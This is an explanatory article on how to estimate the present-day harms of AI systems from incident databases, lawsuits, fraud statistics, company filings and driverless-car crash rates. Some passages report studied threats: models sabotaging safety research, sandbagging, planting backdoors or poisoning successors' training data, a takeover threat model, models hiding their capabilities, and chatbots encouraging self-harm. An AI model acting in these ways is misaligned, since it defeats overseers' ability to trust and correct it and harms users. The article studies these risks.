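# Estimating the present-day risks of AI systems and using the estimates to direct research funding

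## What a risk level is and which risks count as present-day

Estimating the present-day risks of artificial intelligence (AI) means working out how much harm existing AI systems cause, or could cause within the next few years, and how likely that harm is. The evidence comes from incident records, measurements of systems in use, experiments, expert surveys, scenario-based calculations, and the reports that AI developers publish about their own models. These estimates can help the governments, foundations and companies that fund AI safety research choose which dangers to study first. The discipline is young and has taken most of its vocabulary from older fields, mainly nuclear engineering and product safety, where people have argued for decades about what "risk" means.

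### Hazard, harm and risk

Engineers distinguish between hazards and risks, although the two words mean much the same thing in everyday speech. *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference with the ocean, which is a hazard to anyone who wants to cross it. The risk is great in a rowboat but small on the liner *Queen Elizabeth*, because the liner is a better safeguard. An AI model's ability to write malicious code is likewise a hazard. How much risk it creates depends on who can access the model, what they attempt with it, and how well their targets defend themselves.

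For Kaplan and Garrick, a risk analysis answers three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario *s* gets a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets, R = {(s, p, x)}. Critics of early reactor studies objected that no such list is complete. Kaplan and Garrick replied by adding a last row to the list, "other", for the scenarios nobody has thought of, and reasoning about its probability as they would about any other row's. People put general-purpose AI systems to uses their makers never planned, so for these systems the probability of the "other" row needs careful estimation.

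The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a more compact version. In ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards, harm covers injury, ill health, and damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The guide also splits the probability into parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. Take a chatbot that sometimes gives a wrong dose for a medicine. Exposure is the number of people who ask it about doses, the hazardous event is a wrong answer, and the harm may still not follow, because a pharmacist notices. (Another ISO standard, ISO 31000, treats risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced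 AI Risk Management*, set that definition aside because it serves organizations managing their own affairs, whereas the harms of AI can fall on everyone else.)

For a single scenario the arithmetic is one line:

expected annual harm = triggering events per year × probability that an event runs through to harm × harm when it does

Suppose, with invented numbers, that criminals use an AI model to launch 2,000 ransomware attacks a year on small firms, that one attack in fifty succeeds, and that each success costs the victim $100,000. The expected annual harm is 2,000 × 0.02 × $100,000, or $4 million. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page of an engineering textbook, states that multiplying a probability per year by a loss in euros gives a risk in euros per year. For several scenarios, the total risk is the sum of these products. Scenario models of AI risk use the same method, but with many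 more steps and with ranges instead of single numbers.

AI added only part of the $4 million in harm. Without the model, the same criminals might have managed 1,200 attacks and succeeded in one of sixty, for a loss of $2 million. That loss is the baseline, and the other $2 million is the uplift, the part due to AI. An estimate that doesn't subtract the baseline includes losses that would have happened anyway. In this example AI raises both the number of attacks and their success rate. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern for ransomware, where AI collects the targets' email addresses, writes the malicious code and drafts convincing messages.

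Touzet and colleagues argue that a capability is a source of risk and that its test score is only an input to a risk model. The many capability scores that developers publish are therefore not risk estimates, even when they are high. In the formula, a score on a hacking test helps estimate how often an attempt succeeds, and perhaps how many people try, but not how much harm a successful attempt does to the victim.

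Expected annual harm is an average, so it doesn't show a system's tail risk, the part of the risk that lies in rare, very severe outcomes. If one system kills ten people every year and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of killing a million, both have an expected annual harm of ten deaths. Hardly anyone would treat them alike, and a five-year record would almost certainly (99.995 percent) contain no deaths from the second. Kaplan and Garrick disliked the formula "probability times consequence" for this reason and preferred "probability *and* consequence". They proposed a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that large. For the first system the curve drops to zero just above ten deaths. For the second it stays at 1 in 100,000 from one death to a million.

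Kaplan and Garrick distinguished a frequency, which is counted from repeated trials, from a probability, which is a degree of confidence and can therefore be given to an event that has never happened. They calibrated this confidence with a lottery. Giving an event a probability of 0.632 means being as confident of it as of drawing one of the first 632 coupons from a well-mixed basket of a thousand. On this view, a shortage of data is no reason to avoid probabilities, because they are meant for that situation. Risk also depends on what the assessor knows. Kaplan and Garrick recalled a case in Los Angeles in which someone hid a rattlesnake in a man's mailbox; the man would have said it was perfectly safe to reach in. Similarly, an AI developer with private test results and an outsider without them can give different figures for the same model without either making a mistake.

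### Why a level needs a unit, a period and a population

In August 2026 the AI developer Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment (AI systems acting against the intentions of the people responsible for them) in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). These labels don't specify whether "low" means one chance in a hundred or one in a million, or whether it covers a month or the working life of a model. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer may report a risk as a word such as "moderate", as a pair of words for probability and impact, or as a range of percentages beside a range of euros. Only the last format could be used to calculate expected harm, and the calculation would still need a time period.

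How risky an AI system looks depends on what the probability of harm refers to. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) discuss this problem in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act, the EU's main AI law, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. They start with a weather forecast. A 40 percent chance of rain may mean that it rains at some point on four such days in ten, or that it rains for about 40 percent of the day, in which case anyone who stays out will almost certainly get wet. Similarly, an AI system can look low-risk if the probability is that a given interaction causes harm, but high-risk if it is that at least one interaction causes harm during the year.

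An invented example shows the size of the gap. Suppose the chance of serious harm is 1 in 100 million per conversation, people have 2.5 billion conversations with the system each day, and each user has three a day.

| The same risk, stated | Figure |
|---|---|
| per conversation | 1 in 100 million |
| per user, per year | about 1 in 91,000 |
| across all users, per day | 25 cases |
| across all users, per year | about 9,100 cases |

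All four rows are true, but the risk looks small in the top row and large in the bottom one, so the impression a reader gets depends on which row is quoted. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one case in a day is 1 − (1 − p)^N, where p is the chance per conversation and N is the number of conversations that day. Here that chance is about one part in 70 billion short of certainty. The bottom row may include people who would have come to the same harm without the system. If there were 8,000 of them, the uplift from AI would be about 1,100 cases.

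Every rate therefore has to be given with its exposure, the amount of use over which one counts harm. Exposure may be measured in conversations or users per year for chatbots, and in miles for self-driving cars. Gasiola and colleagues point out that the choice of unit matters most for small harms that add up. One post on a social media platform may affect a user's mental health only slightly, so counting harm per post will always make it look negligible.

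Gasiola and colleagues also see room for what they call risk hacking. The EU law lets companies argue that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk in practice, and they found no official method for the calculation, so a company can choose the interpretation that suits it. It can even gain by collecting less data, because someone who accepts only observed frequencies will put the probability of an unobserved harm at zero. If the maker of the invented system reviews a million conversations, there is a 99 percent chance that it finds no case, and the estimate is then zero. But a standard rule of thumb puts the upper 95 percent confidence limit, after no cases in *n* trials, at about 3/*n*. For this review the limit is three in a million, which at 2.5 billion conversations a day allows 7,500 cases daily, or about 2.7 million a year. Gasiola and colleagues recommend asking for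 estimates under several interpretations, and the example suggests why a single figure is not enough.

They are less even-handed about extreme but unlikely harms. Multiplying probability by severity can put such a harm in the lowest class, and they read the EU law as considering severity first, because it bans some uses outright, such as live facial recognition by police in public places (with exceptions), regardless of how often harm would follow. An assessor who works this way sorts hazards by how bad they could be and estimates probabilities only for the worst. This saves work but neglects mild harms that add up.

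### Where present-day risk begins and ends

A risk is present-day if the AI system already exists and the harm would occur within a stated period of at most about five years. The five-year limit is a convention, but a reasonable one, because developers replace their models so quickly that a longer forecast is mostly about systems nobody has built. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. It is defined by severity alone, regardless of the system or the date, so a risk can be both present-day and existential. Most writing on AI and extinction concerns future systems, which is why funders argue over present *or* future risks, but an existing model that could cause an irreversible catastrophe next year would pose both kinds of risk.

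The definition is harder to apply to models that a company uses only internally. Axios reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model, "Model 2", that was apparently more powerful than Mythos, the top of its range. Staff used Model 2 heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work, in which a model carries out long tasks largely by itself. A definition that started at the date of release would exclude Model 2, but its risk is present-day because it already exists and acts. Only the measure of exposure has to change, from conversations with the public to something like tasks performed with access to the company's systems. Ziosi and colleagues consider such internal use under-scrutinised because developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first, and outsiders know little about how they decide to do so.

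Dependence on chatbots also fits the formula poorly, because it has no triggering event. A person relies on a chatbot a little more each month, and no single conversation causes the harm, so there is nothing to enter as the formula's first term. The ISO/IEC guide allows safety standards to cover long-term health consequences, and the definition of present-day risk does not exclude them. An assessor can count people instead of events, for example new cases of dependence per million users per year, minus the cases expected among similar people who do not use chatbots. Harm that appears after the stated period needs a separate entry, or the estimate will understate slow harms.

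The hardest case to classify is a present system that damages later safety work. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models that Anthropic had already deployed and found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the models' own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to later catastrophes. An April 2026 Anthropic report lists ways this might happen. A model could quietly hold back effort on safety research, undermine particular projects, plant backdoors in code for the benefit of future misaligned models, or poison the data used to train its successors. The sabotage would fall within the five years, but any resulting catastrophe might not. The sensible course is to count the sabotage as a present-day event, with a probability per year, and leave the eventual catastrophe to estimates of future risk. Otherwise both totals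 would include the same deaths. The drawback is that the present-day figure then contains an event with no harm attached, which a reader who looks only at expected annual harm will overlook.

In an early study of extreme risk from existing systems, *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, Baum (2024) asked whether the language models of the time, such as GPT-4, could seize control of the world with catastrophic results. Baum used earlier theory to identify seven characteristics that a system might need for a takeover. Six are abilities: amplifying its own intelligence, strategizing, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology, and being economically productive. The seventh is having dangerous goals. The risk is R = P_T × P_K, where P_T is the probability that a system is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities, and P_K is the probability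 that catastrophe follows if it is able to. Baum did not estimate either probability, and R does not refer to a specific period, so the result is a judgement about a type of system and cannot be compared with an annual rate.

Baum judged P_T to be "low—perhaps very low", giving most weight to planning, where the models did badly. When asked for a sentence that would still make sense with its words reversed, GPT-4 offered "We need both to survive", which reverses to "Survive to both need we". Human attackers used the models as hacking tools, but the models did not run their own operations, and people with large budgets, rather than the models, were driving AI research. Baum did not put the probability at zero because the models might have undiscovered abilities, the list of what a takeover requires might be wrong, or the models might be hiding what they could do.

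AI models have become more capable since Baum assessed them. Anthropic's staff routinely give long tasks to their models. Axios reported that in August 2026 OpenAI was slowing the release of its model Astra because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to carry out research and development on their own was growing faster. According to a story on Webull the same month, the company still rated the overall risk from such automated research as low, but with less confidence than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests had begun to miss increases in what the models can do. Baum had written that models doing most of the leading work on new models would be a much bigger concern. Anthropic held that its models had not yet reached its own threshold for extra safeguards in this area. These developments weaken the main reasons for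 the 2024 rating, though they don't show that a current model could take over the world. Baum advised monitoring these abilities and considering stronger measures if they grew.

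## Records of incidents, lawsuits and losses

The most direct way to estimate present-day risk is to count the harm that has already happened. Several public databases collect cases of harm from AI, people file lawsuits over it, and in 2026 the FBI published its first figures on fraud that involves AI. These records show what kinds of harm occur, but they are much weaker evidence of how often harm occurs, because nobody knows what share of all cases they contain.

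### How the databases collect and grade cases

Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database (AIID). Human editors then decide whether each one describes an incident, meaning an alleged harm or near-harm to people, property or the environment that involves an AI system. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database in spring 2026. Of the 5,866 submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, most of whom passed on articles they happened to read. By late September the incident numbers had reached 1,697. One new entry that month concerned an Australian patient whose doctor's AI note-taking tool had added a false claim about psychedelic mushrooms to her medical record. Another concerned a police lieutenant in Kansas who had used a license-plate reader system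 to follow his estranged wife. A local station had covered the Kansas case in October 2022, so the count for a given year can keep growing long afterward.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, uses software instead. A news platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. The OECD defines a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to an incident, which is narrower than the engineers' meaning. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in the OECD's monitor, together about ten times the AIID's total. Part of the difference comes from duplicates. The software processes news in four-day windows, so a single death can produce several entries as the lawsuit and trial follow.

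Human curators run a third collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies). In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) merged all three collections in September 2026, after removing duplicates and the OECD entries in which no harm had occurred. That left 9,001 incidents since January 2016, of which 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor.

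The choice of database can change the apparent size of a problem. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled 1,331 incidents involving children: 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. A researcher using only the OECD monitor would have counted about 24 times as many incidents as one using only the AIID.

The usual source for severity is the MIT AI Incident Tracker, which uses a language model to grade the AIID's cases. MIT's *Harm Taxonomy* lists 13 types of harm, such as physical harm, financial loss and psychological harm, and a scale of five levels from negligible to catastrophic. One incident can count under several types, and a case with no reported harm of some type counts as negligible for that type. Adding up the counts across types therefore counts many cases more than once and overstates the share of mild ones.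 Because the scale rates single incidents, it leaves out harms that build up over many events, such as lost jobs.

MIT reports that the model agrees with human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, but experts may not agree very well about severity. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Jiao and colleagues' two coders reached 0.73 on the type of harm, but only 0.58 on which unconfirmed cases to flag for a plausible worst outcome.

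*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler grading, which separates cases that hurt someone from cases that only showed that harm was possible. It covers 487 events from 2022 to 2026 involving AI agents, systems that act through software tools with some independence, and records how each case came to light.

| How the case came to light | Records | Records with real harm |
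|---|---|---|
| An attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| A failure with no attacker | 92 | 87 |
| A flaw that someone found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| A research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the 487 cases, 184 (38 percent) did real harm. But that share depends mostly on how many cases come from each row. If security researchers published twice as many flaws next year, the share would fall even though agents had become no safer. Among the 336 cases in which a generative system itself took the action, 24 percent did real harm. That figure rose to 40 percent when the ten websites that supplied the most cases were left out. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn against treating the share as the risk of using an agent.

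The OECD's software has to separate harm from possible harm in thousands of entries, which can be awkward. OECD's *Anthropic Raises AI Misalignment and Cybersecurity Risk in Latest Model Report* concerns the risk report in which Anthropic discussed its unreleased Model 2. The machine-written explanation classes the event as a hazard, on the grounds that the model could plausibly cause harm and that no actual harm or incident has occurred. Yet the machine-written summary just above it mentions recent internal cyber incidents. The report's publication triggered the entry. If Anthropic had kept its assessment private, the OECD's hazard count would be one lower, but the danger from Model 2 would be the same. A count of this kind can therefore penalize developers for candor.

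### What has to happen before a harm becomes a record

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that a harm must pass before it appears in a public database, and different harms drop out at each stage. Someone first has to notice the harm. When a credit-scoring model penalizes people from certain postcodes, each applicant sees only their own refusal, so nobody notices the pattern. Someone then has to connect the harm to AI. A father who sends money to a caller with his son's voice may never make that connection if he doesn't know that software can copy a voice. After that, a record of the harm has to survive. A regulator who investigates a fatal crash of a self-driving car will keep a file, but many other fields have no such regulator.

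The record must then reach someone willing to report it. Companies have reasons to keep their failures quiet, and governments withhold some terrorism cases for national security reasons. At the fifth stage, the database's editors have to pick up the report, which is less likely if the story is in a language other than English or no longer seems new. Finally, the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Editors who want discrete incidents will reject an account of a general pattern, however much harm it describes.

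Most of the harms that remain are sudden and dramatic, and affect identifiable people who speak English and have the means to complain. The chances of passing each of the six stages also multiply. If a harm has a 61 percent chance at each stage, only about 5 percent of harms end up in the database. If the chance is 68 percent, about 10 percent do.

The number of recorded incidents can rise alarmingly just because a larger share of harms gets recorded. Suppose that 10,000 harms occur every year. If the share recorded in a database rises from 5 to 10 percent, the annual count doubles from 500 to 1,000, even though the harm hasn't changed. A falling share can also hide an increase in harm. If harms doubled to 20,000 a year while journalists lost interest and the recorded share halved from 5 to 2.5 percent, the count would stay at 500. Reports of AI incidents rose by 50 percent a year from 2022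 to 2024, according to Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*. That is a factor of 2.25 in two years, not much more than the doubling in the example, so better reporting could account for most of it.

Epidemiologists can sometimes estimate how many cases are missing from the overlap between two lists. If two independent lists hold 100 and 200 cases and have 20 in common, the total is about 100 × 200 / 20, or 1,000. This doesn't work well for AI incidents, because the AIID and the OECD monitor draw on much the same news. Their overlap is larger than it would be if they were independent, so the method would underestimate the total. Kumar and colleagues make the same point about their 17 source channels, where duplicate reports can't be used to work out how many events nobody disclosed.

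An analyst can still put bounds on how much the missing cases might change an estimate. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend a kind of bounds developed by the economist Charles Manski, which widen as the unreported share grows. Suppose a database holds a tenth of all incidents, and 24 percent of the recorded ones did real harm. The other nine-tenths could all be harmless or all be harmful, so the share of all incidents that did real harm lies between 2.4 and 92.4 percent, a range of 90 points, which equals the unreported share.

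To narrow the range of possible changes in harm, the analyst has to assume what share of harms is recorded. If the recorded share was somewhere between 5 and 10 percent in each year, the count that rose from 500 to 1,000 implies 5,000 to 10,000 harms in the first year and 10,000 to 20,000 in the second. Harm may then have stayed level, quadrupled, or risen by some amount in between. If the recorded share could have been as low as 2 percent, harm may have fallen by as much as 60 percent or risen as much as tenfold. A rising count proves that harm rose only if the count grew by a larger factor than the ratio of the highest plausible recorded share to the lowest. For most harms from AI, nobody has evidence that would keep that ratio small.

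### Dividing incidents by usage

Even a complete count of incidents would rise as more people used AI. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report on insuring AI, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to measure incidents relative to usage, much as road deaths are measured per mile driven. They built one index of incidents and one of usage for 2023 to 2025.

| Index | Series | What it measures |
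|---|---|---|
| Incidents | AIID | Reported incidents involving generative or frontier AI |
| Incidents | OpenAI | Average of notices received under the EU's Digital Services Act, OpenAI's own moderation actions, and content reported to NCMEC, the US center for missing and exploited children |
| Incidents | Anthropic | Average of banned accounts and content reported to NCMEC |
| Incidents | Lawsuits | 173 suits over generative or frontier AI |
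| Usage | Gemini | Monthly users |
| Usage | ChatGPT | Weekly users |
| Usage | ChatGPT messages | Messages per day, from 2024 only |
| Usage | Tokens | Units of text and other data that models process, across providers |
| Usage | Business spending | Yearly spending on access to models, with double weight |

They set each series to 1 in its first year and averaged the series in each index. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents grew by roughly 100 percent a year and usage by roughly 350 percent. The ratio of the incident index to the usage index fell to 19.6 percent of its 2023 value.

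Trout and colleagues then checked whether the result depended on any single series. The 2025 ratio was 11.2 percent without the ChatGPT user numbers, 30.9 percent without the AIID, and in between when they left out any one of the other seven series. When they left out every possible pair of series, the ratio fell in 35 of the 36 tests. It rose sharply in the remaining test, which removed both the AIID and the lawsuits and left the two companies' own disclosures as the only measure of incidents. The incident index in that test reached 145.8. They attribute this largely to missing data, because OpenAI's disclosures for 2023 are incomplete and Anthropic's contain nothing usable.

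That explanation is reasonable, but it means the evidence for the decline comes from press reports and lawsuits, and the company data cannot confirm it. The gaps seem to affect the other tests too. Four series that average 3.77 add up to 15.08, so any three of them can average at most 5.03, but the published index without the AIID is 5.94. The difference presumably comes from how the calculation treats missing years.

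One comparison in the report avoids some of these problems by using a single company. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about an eighth. Violations per message could have fallen further if OpenAI also got better at detecting them. When Trout and colleagues divided AIID incidents by business spending, the ratio fell to 8.7 percent of its starting value in two years. Spending had grown 25-fold, but most of the recorded incidents involved consumers.

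Trout and colleagues make only modest claims for the exercise. Three annual figures are too few to establish a trend statistically. The incident index combines actual harms, misuse that companies stopped and allegations in court, and it does not distinguish near-misses from injuries. Businesses rarely publicize their own failures. The ratio does not measure the absolute level of risk or how losses are distributed, so it could fall while rare disasters became more likely. The same report suggests that the worst incidents are becoming more serious, from a chatbot's invented refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

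They also suspect that under-reporting is growing, because everyday AI failures stop being news. For incidents per unit of use to have stayed level, the recorded share would have had to drop to about a fifth, say from 10 percent to 2 percent. That would be a steep drop in two years, so some real improvement seems likely. But the usage index is inflated, because newer models use many more tokens to reason through a question and Google runs AI on every search. The direction of the result is therefore easier to believe than its size. For estimating annual harm, the near-quadrupling of the incident index matters as much as the ratio of incidents to use.

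Mengesha and colleagues tried the same division for one harm. They asked how often a chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with US users seeking support over them. The databases gave very different answers for 2025. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general articles. The AIID had 12 entries, which represented between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm, nearly all of them from two entries that summarized many cases.

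The researchers then made their own estimate from OpenAI's published figures, assuming that other chatbots behave like ChatGPT. The estimated number of conversations with harmful or inadequate replies rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025, while the number in which such replies could occur rose from 4 million to 12 million. The rate of bad replies thus fell from 60 to about 33 percent, although the number grew by two-thirds. Allowing for error in the inputs, Mengesha and colleagues gave 59 percent weight to the conclusion that exposure was rising and the rate falling, and 32 percent to the data being too weak to classify. They estimated bad replies, most of which may lead to no injury. Still, the gap between three recorded cases and an estimated 4 million conversations suggests that little of this harm reaches the news.

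### What companies tell their investors

Company filings might fill some of the gaps, because US law requires listed companies to tell investors about material risks, those that a reasonable investor would consider important. Allmendinger and colleagues tested this with 18,229 filings by 328 companies to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. They used language models to sort both the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, and on samples of 100 the models' labels closely matched a human coder's. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could compare the company's disclosures before and after the incident.

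In half of these incidents (950), the company did not disclose the relevant type of risk before or after the incident. In 845 it disclosed the risk both times, in 99 only afterwards, and in seven only before. In one example from November 2024, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had already warned investors about that type of risk. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet disclosed no corresponding risk in its filings before or after.

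Companies disclosed the type of risk behind 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security flaws, but behind only 2 percent of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. To check whether this was only because companies list more technical risks, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the risk types a thousand times among each company's incidents within a year. By chance alone, companies would have warned in advance of 54 percent of system failures and 29 percent of social harms. They actually warned of 62 percent and 1 percent. The researchers conclude that companies disclose a harm when it can cost them money. Someone who suffers discrimination can complain or sue, but a harm spread across the public rarely gives any one person a claim.

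Filings are also a poor source of new cases. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, less than 2 percent. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla, which Allmendinger and colleagues cite, found that companies had disclosed the specific incident in 1.3 percent of the cases it traced. Tesla had warned of the relevant type of risk before 93 percent of its incidents, but a standing warning about driver-assistance accidents does not show how many occurred.

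Disclosure has increased quickly, and the share of incidents with no matching disclosure fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. A count of AI risks in SEC filings would therefore have risen sharply over those years even if the risks had not. The filings also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

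### Losses from fraud

Fraud is one of the few harms for which an official body records losses in dollars. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center and for the first time separates those that refer to AI. PPC Land reported that there were 22,364 of these in 2025, with losses of more than $893 million. All complaints together numbered 1,008,597, with losses of $20.877 billion. Complaints that referred to AI therefore made up 2.2 percent of the total and 4.3 percent of the losses, and their average loss, about $40,000, was nearly twice the overall average.

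That difference does not show that AI makes fraud more lucrative. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, or about 71 percent. These scams cause large losses with or without AI, and HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* describes them as the main driver of fraud losses in general. A fair comparison would be between AI-assisted investment scams and other investment scams.

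The $893 million could overstate or understate the harm from AI. A victim who never suspected a cloned voice or a machine-written message will not mention AI, and the FBI accepts that its figure may be too low. But a complaint about a fraudulent "AI trading" fund mentions AI even if the fraudsters used none. The figure also doesn't subtract the losses that would have occurred without AI. Many of the same criminals would have stolen from the same people with scripts they wrote themselves, so AI could have added far less than $893 million in losses even if all of those complaints involved it.

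The FBI's count also omits losses that victims never report. TechSpot's *Online fraud is a $150 billion nightmare for Americans* (2026) compares the $20.9 billion in reported losses with an estimate of $150 billion, which would mean that victims report about 14 percent of what they lose. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) compares a different total for reported scams, $15.9 billion, with estimates of more than $500 billion a year, or about 3 percent. If people reported AI-related fraud at these rates, the true losses would be between $6 billion and $28 billion. Nobody knows whether they do, and the range would still include losses that AI did not cause. The range mainly shows that the result depends far more on the reporting rate than on the precision of the FBI's count.

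A trend would be just as hard to establish, because 2025 is the first year with a separate AI figure. The next reports may well show a steep rise, partly because victims and the FBI will have learned to look for AI. Mengesha and colleagues tried to classify the trend in deepfake scams, in which criminals use AI-made images, video or audio of real people, but concluded that the available data were insufficient. Fraudsters do not disclose how many people they target, and most failed attempts go unreported.

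### Lawsuits as evidence

Lawsuits contain more detail than most news reports, and a court can compel a company to hand over conversations and internal documents. They are harder to use as statistics. The 173 suits in Trout and colleagues' incident index came from a George Washington University database that includes both copyright disputes, such as the one between the *Toronto Star* and OpenAI, and claims of physical injury. The number of suits also depends on what lawyers think they can win.

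*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes eight complaints by state attorneys general and five by private plaintiffs from one week in October 2026. The eight states had coordinated their action and used the same outside lawyers, and large parts of their complaints were identical. A database could defensibly count the states' complaints as one dispute or as eight.

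Suits over deaths are the most serious. In the same month, Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents plaintiffs, announced three new cases against OpenAI, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. The claims in the three suits include product liability, wrongful death, manslaughter, and encouraging suicide (Gibson, 2026, *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence*). Other suits concern violence against third parties. James Gates, for example, alleges that ChatGPT helped his wife plan how to kill him (Hindustan Times, 2026, *From murders to suicides*).

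These complaints give the plaintiffs' account, and a court may never rule on it. Google and Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, agreed in January 2026 to settle lawsuits over teenagers' suicides and mental health, according to a CNN story that Mengesha and colleagues cite. A settlement compensates families but usually leaves open whether the chatbot caused the death. If a case goes to trial, the court decides one person's case and has no reason to ask how common such deaths are.

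The baseline is especially hard to establish for suicide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 million people use a chatbot and that 10 in every 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year without it. About 10,000 users would die each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and many of them would have talked to it beforehand. If it caused 200 more deaths, the total would rise by 2 percent, and families in both groups might find equally distressing conversations. There could be far fewer than 200 lawsuits, because most families never see the conversations, or more than 200, because some would sue over deaths the chatbot did not cause. The chatbot could also have prevented some deaths, which no lawsuit would record. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot.

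## Rates of harm measured while systems are in use

Public incident databases cannot show how often AI causes harm, because they miss most cases and do not record how much people use the systems. Some companies can count both incidents and use, since they log every mile their cars drive or every message their users send. The resulting rates are useful for estimating risk only if the incidents counted are harms and someone has worked out how many would have happened without AI.

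### Self-driving cars

The best measurements come from driverless taxis. Waymo operates them in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human at the wheel. The company publishes its crash rates next to an estimate of how often human drivers crash in the same areas.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
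|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 crashes that injured someone, where human drivers would have been in about 1,020. They were in about 3 crashes that caused serious injury or death, compared with about 58 for human drivers. With human drivers as the baseline, the added risk from AI is negative.

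The comparison is valid only if it counts the same kinds of crash for driverless cars and human drivers. Operators of driverless cars must tell the US road safety regulator about any contact that causes or allegedly causes damage, however slight. The human figures come from police reports, which omit many minor collisions and about 32 percent of crashes with injuries. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or deploy airbags, and raises the human injury rate to account for unreported crashes. Without that correction, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 percent. The other two rows are not corrected in this way, so they probably understate the human rate.

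Location matters even more, with human drivers having 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. To estimate the human rate, Waymo uses crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most.

Comparisons can also mislead when one rate counts crashes and the other counts crashed vehicles. If two people each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A Waymo car that drives 100 miles and collides with someone else's car has the same record as either of them, but it would look twice as dangerous when compared with the rate of one crash per 200 miles. Waymo avoids this by counting crashed vehicles for both its own cars and human drivers. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes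 and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles.

The human drivers still include drunk and distracted ones, because Waymo has no mileage data that would let it remove them. Waymo also doesn't adjust for the time of day. Older cars seem to explain little of the gap. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of recent models. Crashes are counted regardless of who was at fault, including those in which someone hits a Waymo car from behind at a red light. Front-to-rear collisions made up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. Waymo did the analysis itself, but outsiders can repeat it because the crash reports and mileage are public.

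The estimate has hardly changed between updates. Waymo reported 92 percent fewer serious crashes at 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent fewer at 220 million. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because each update includes all the earlier miles. The most recent three months made up less than a fifth of the total, so a rise in serious crashes during those months would barely change the estimate.

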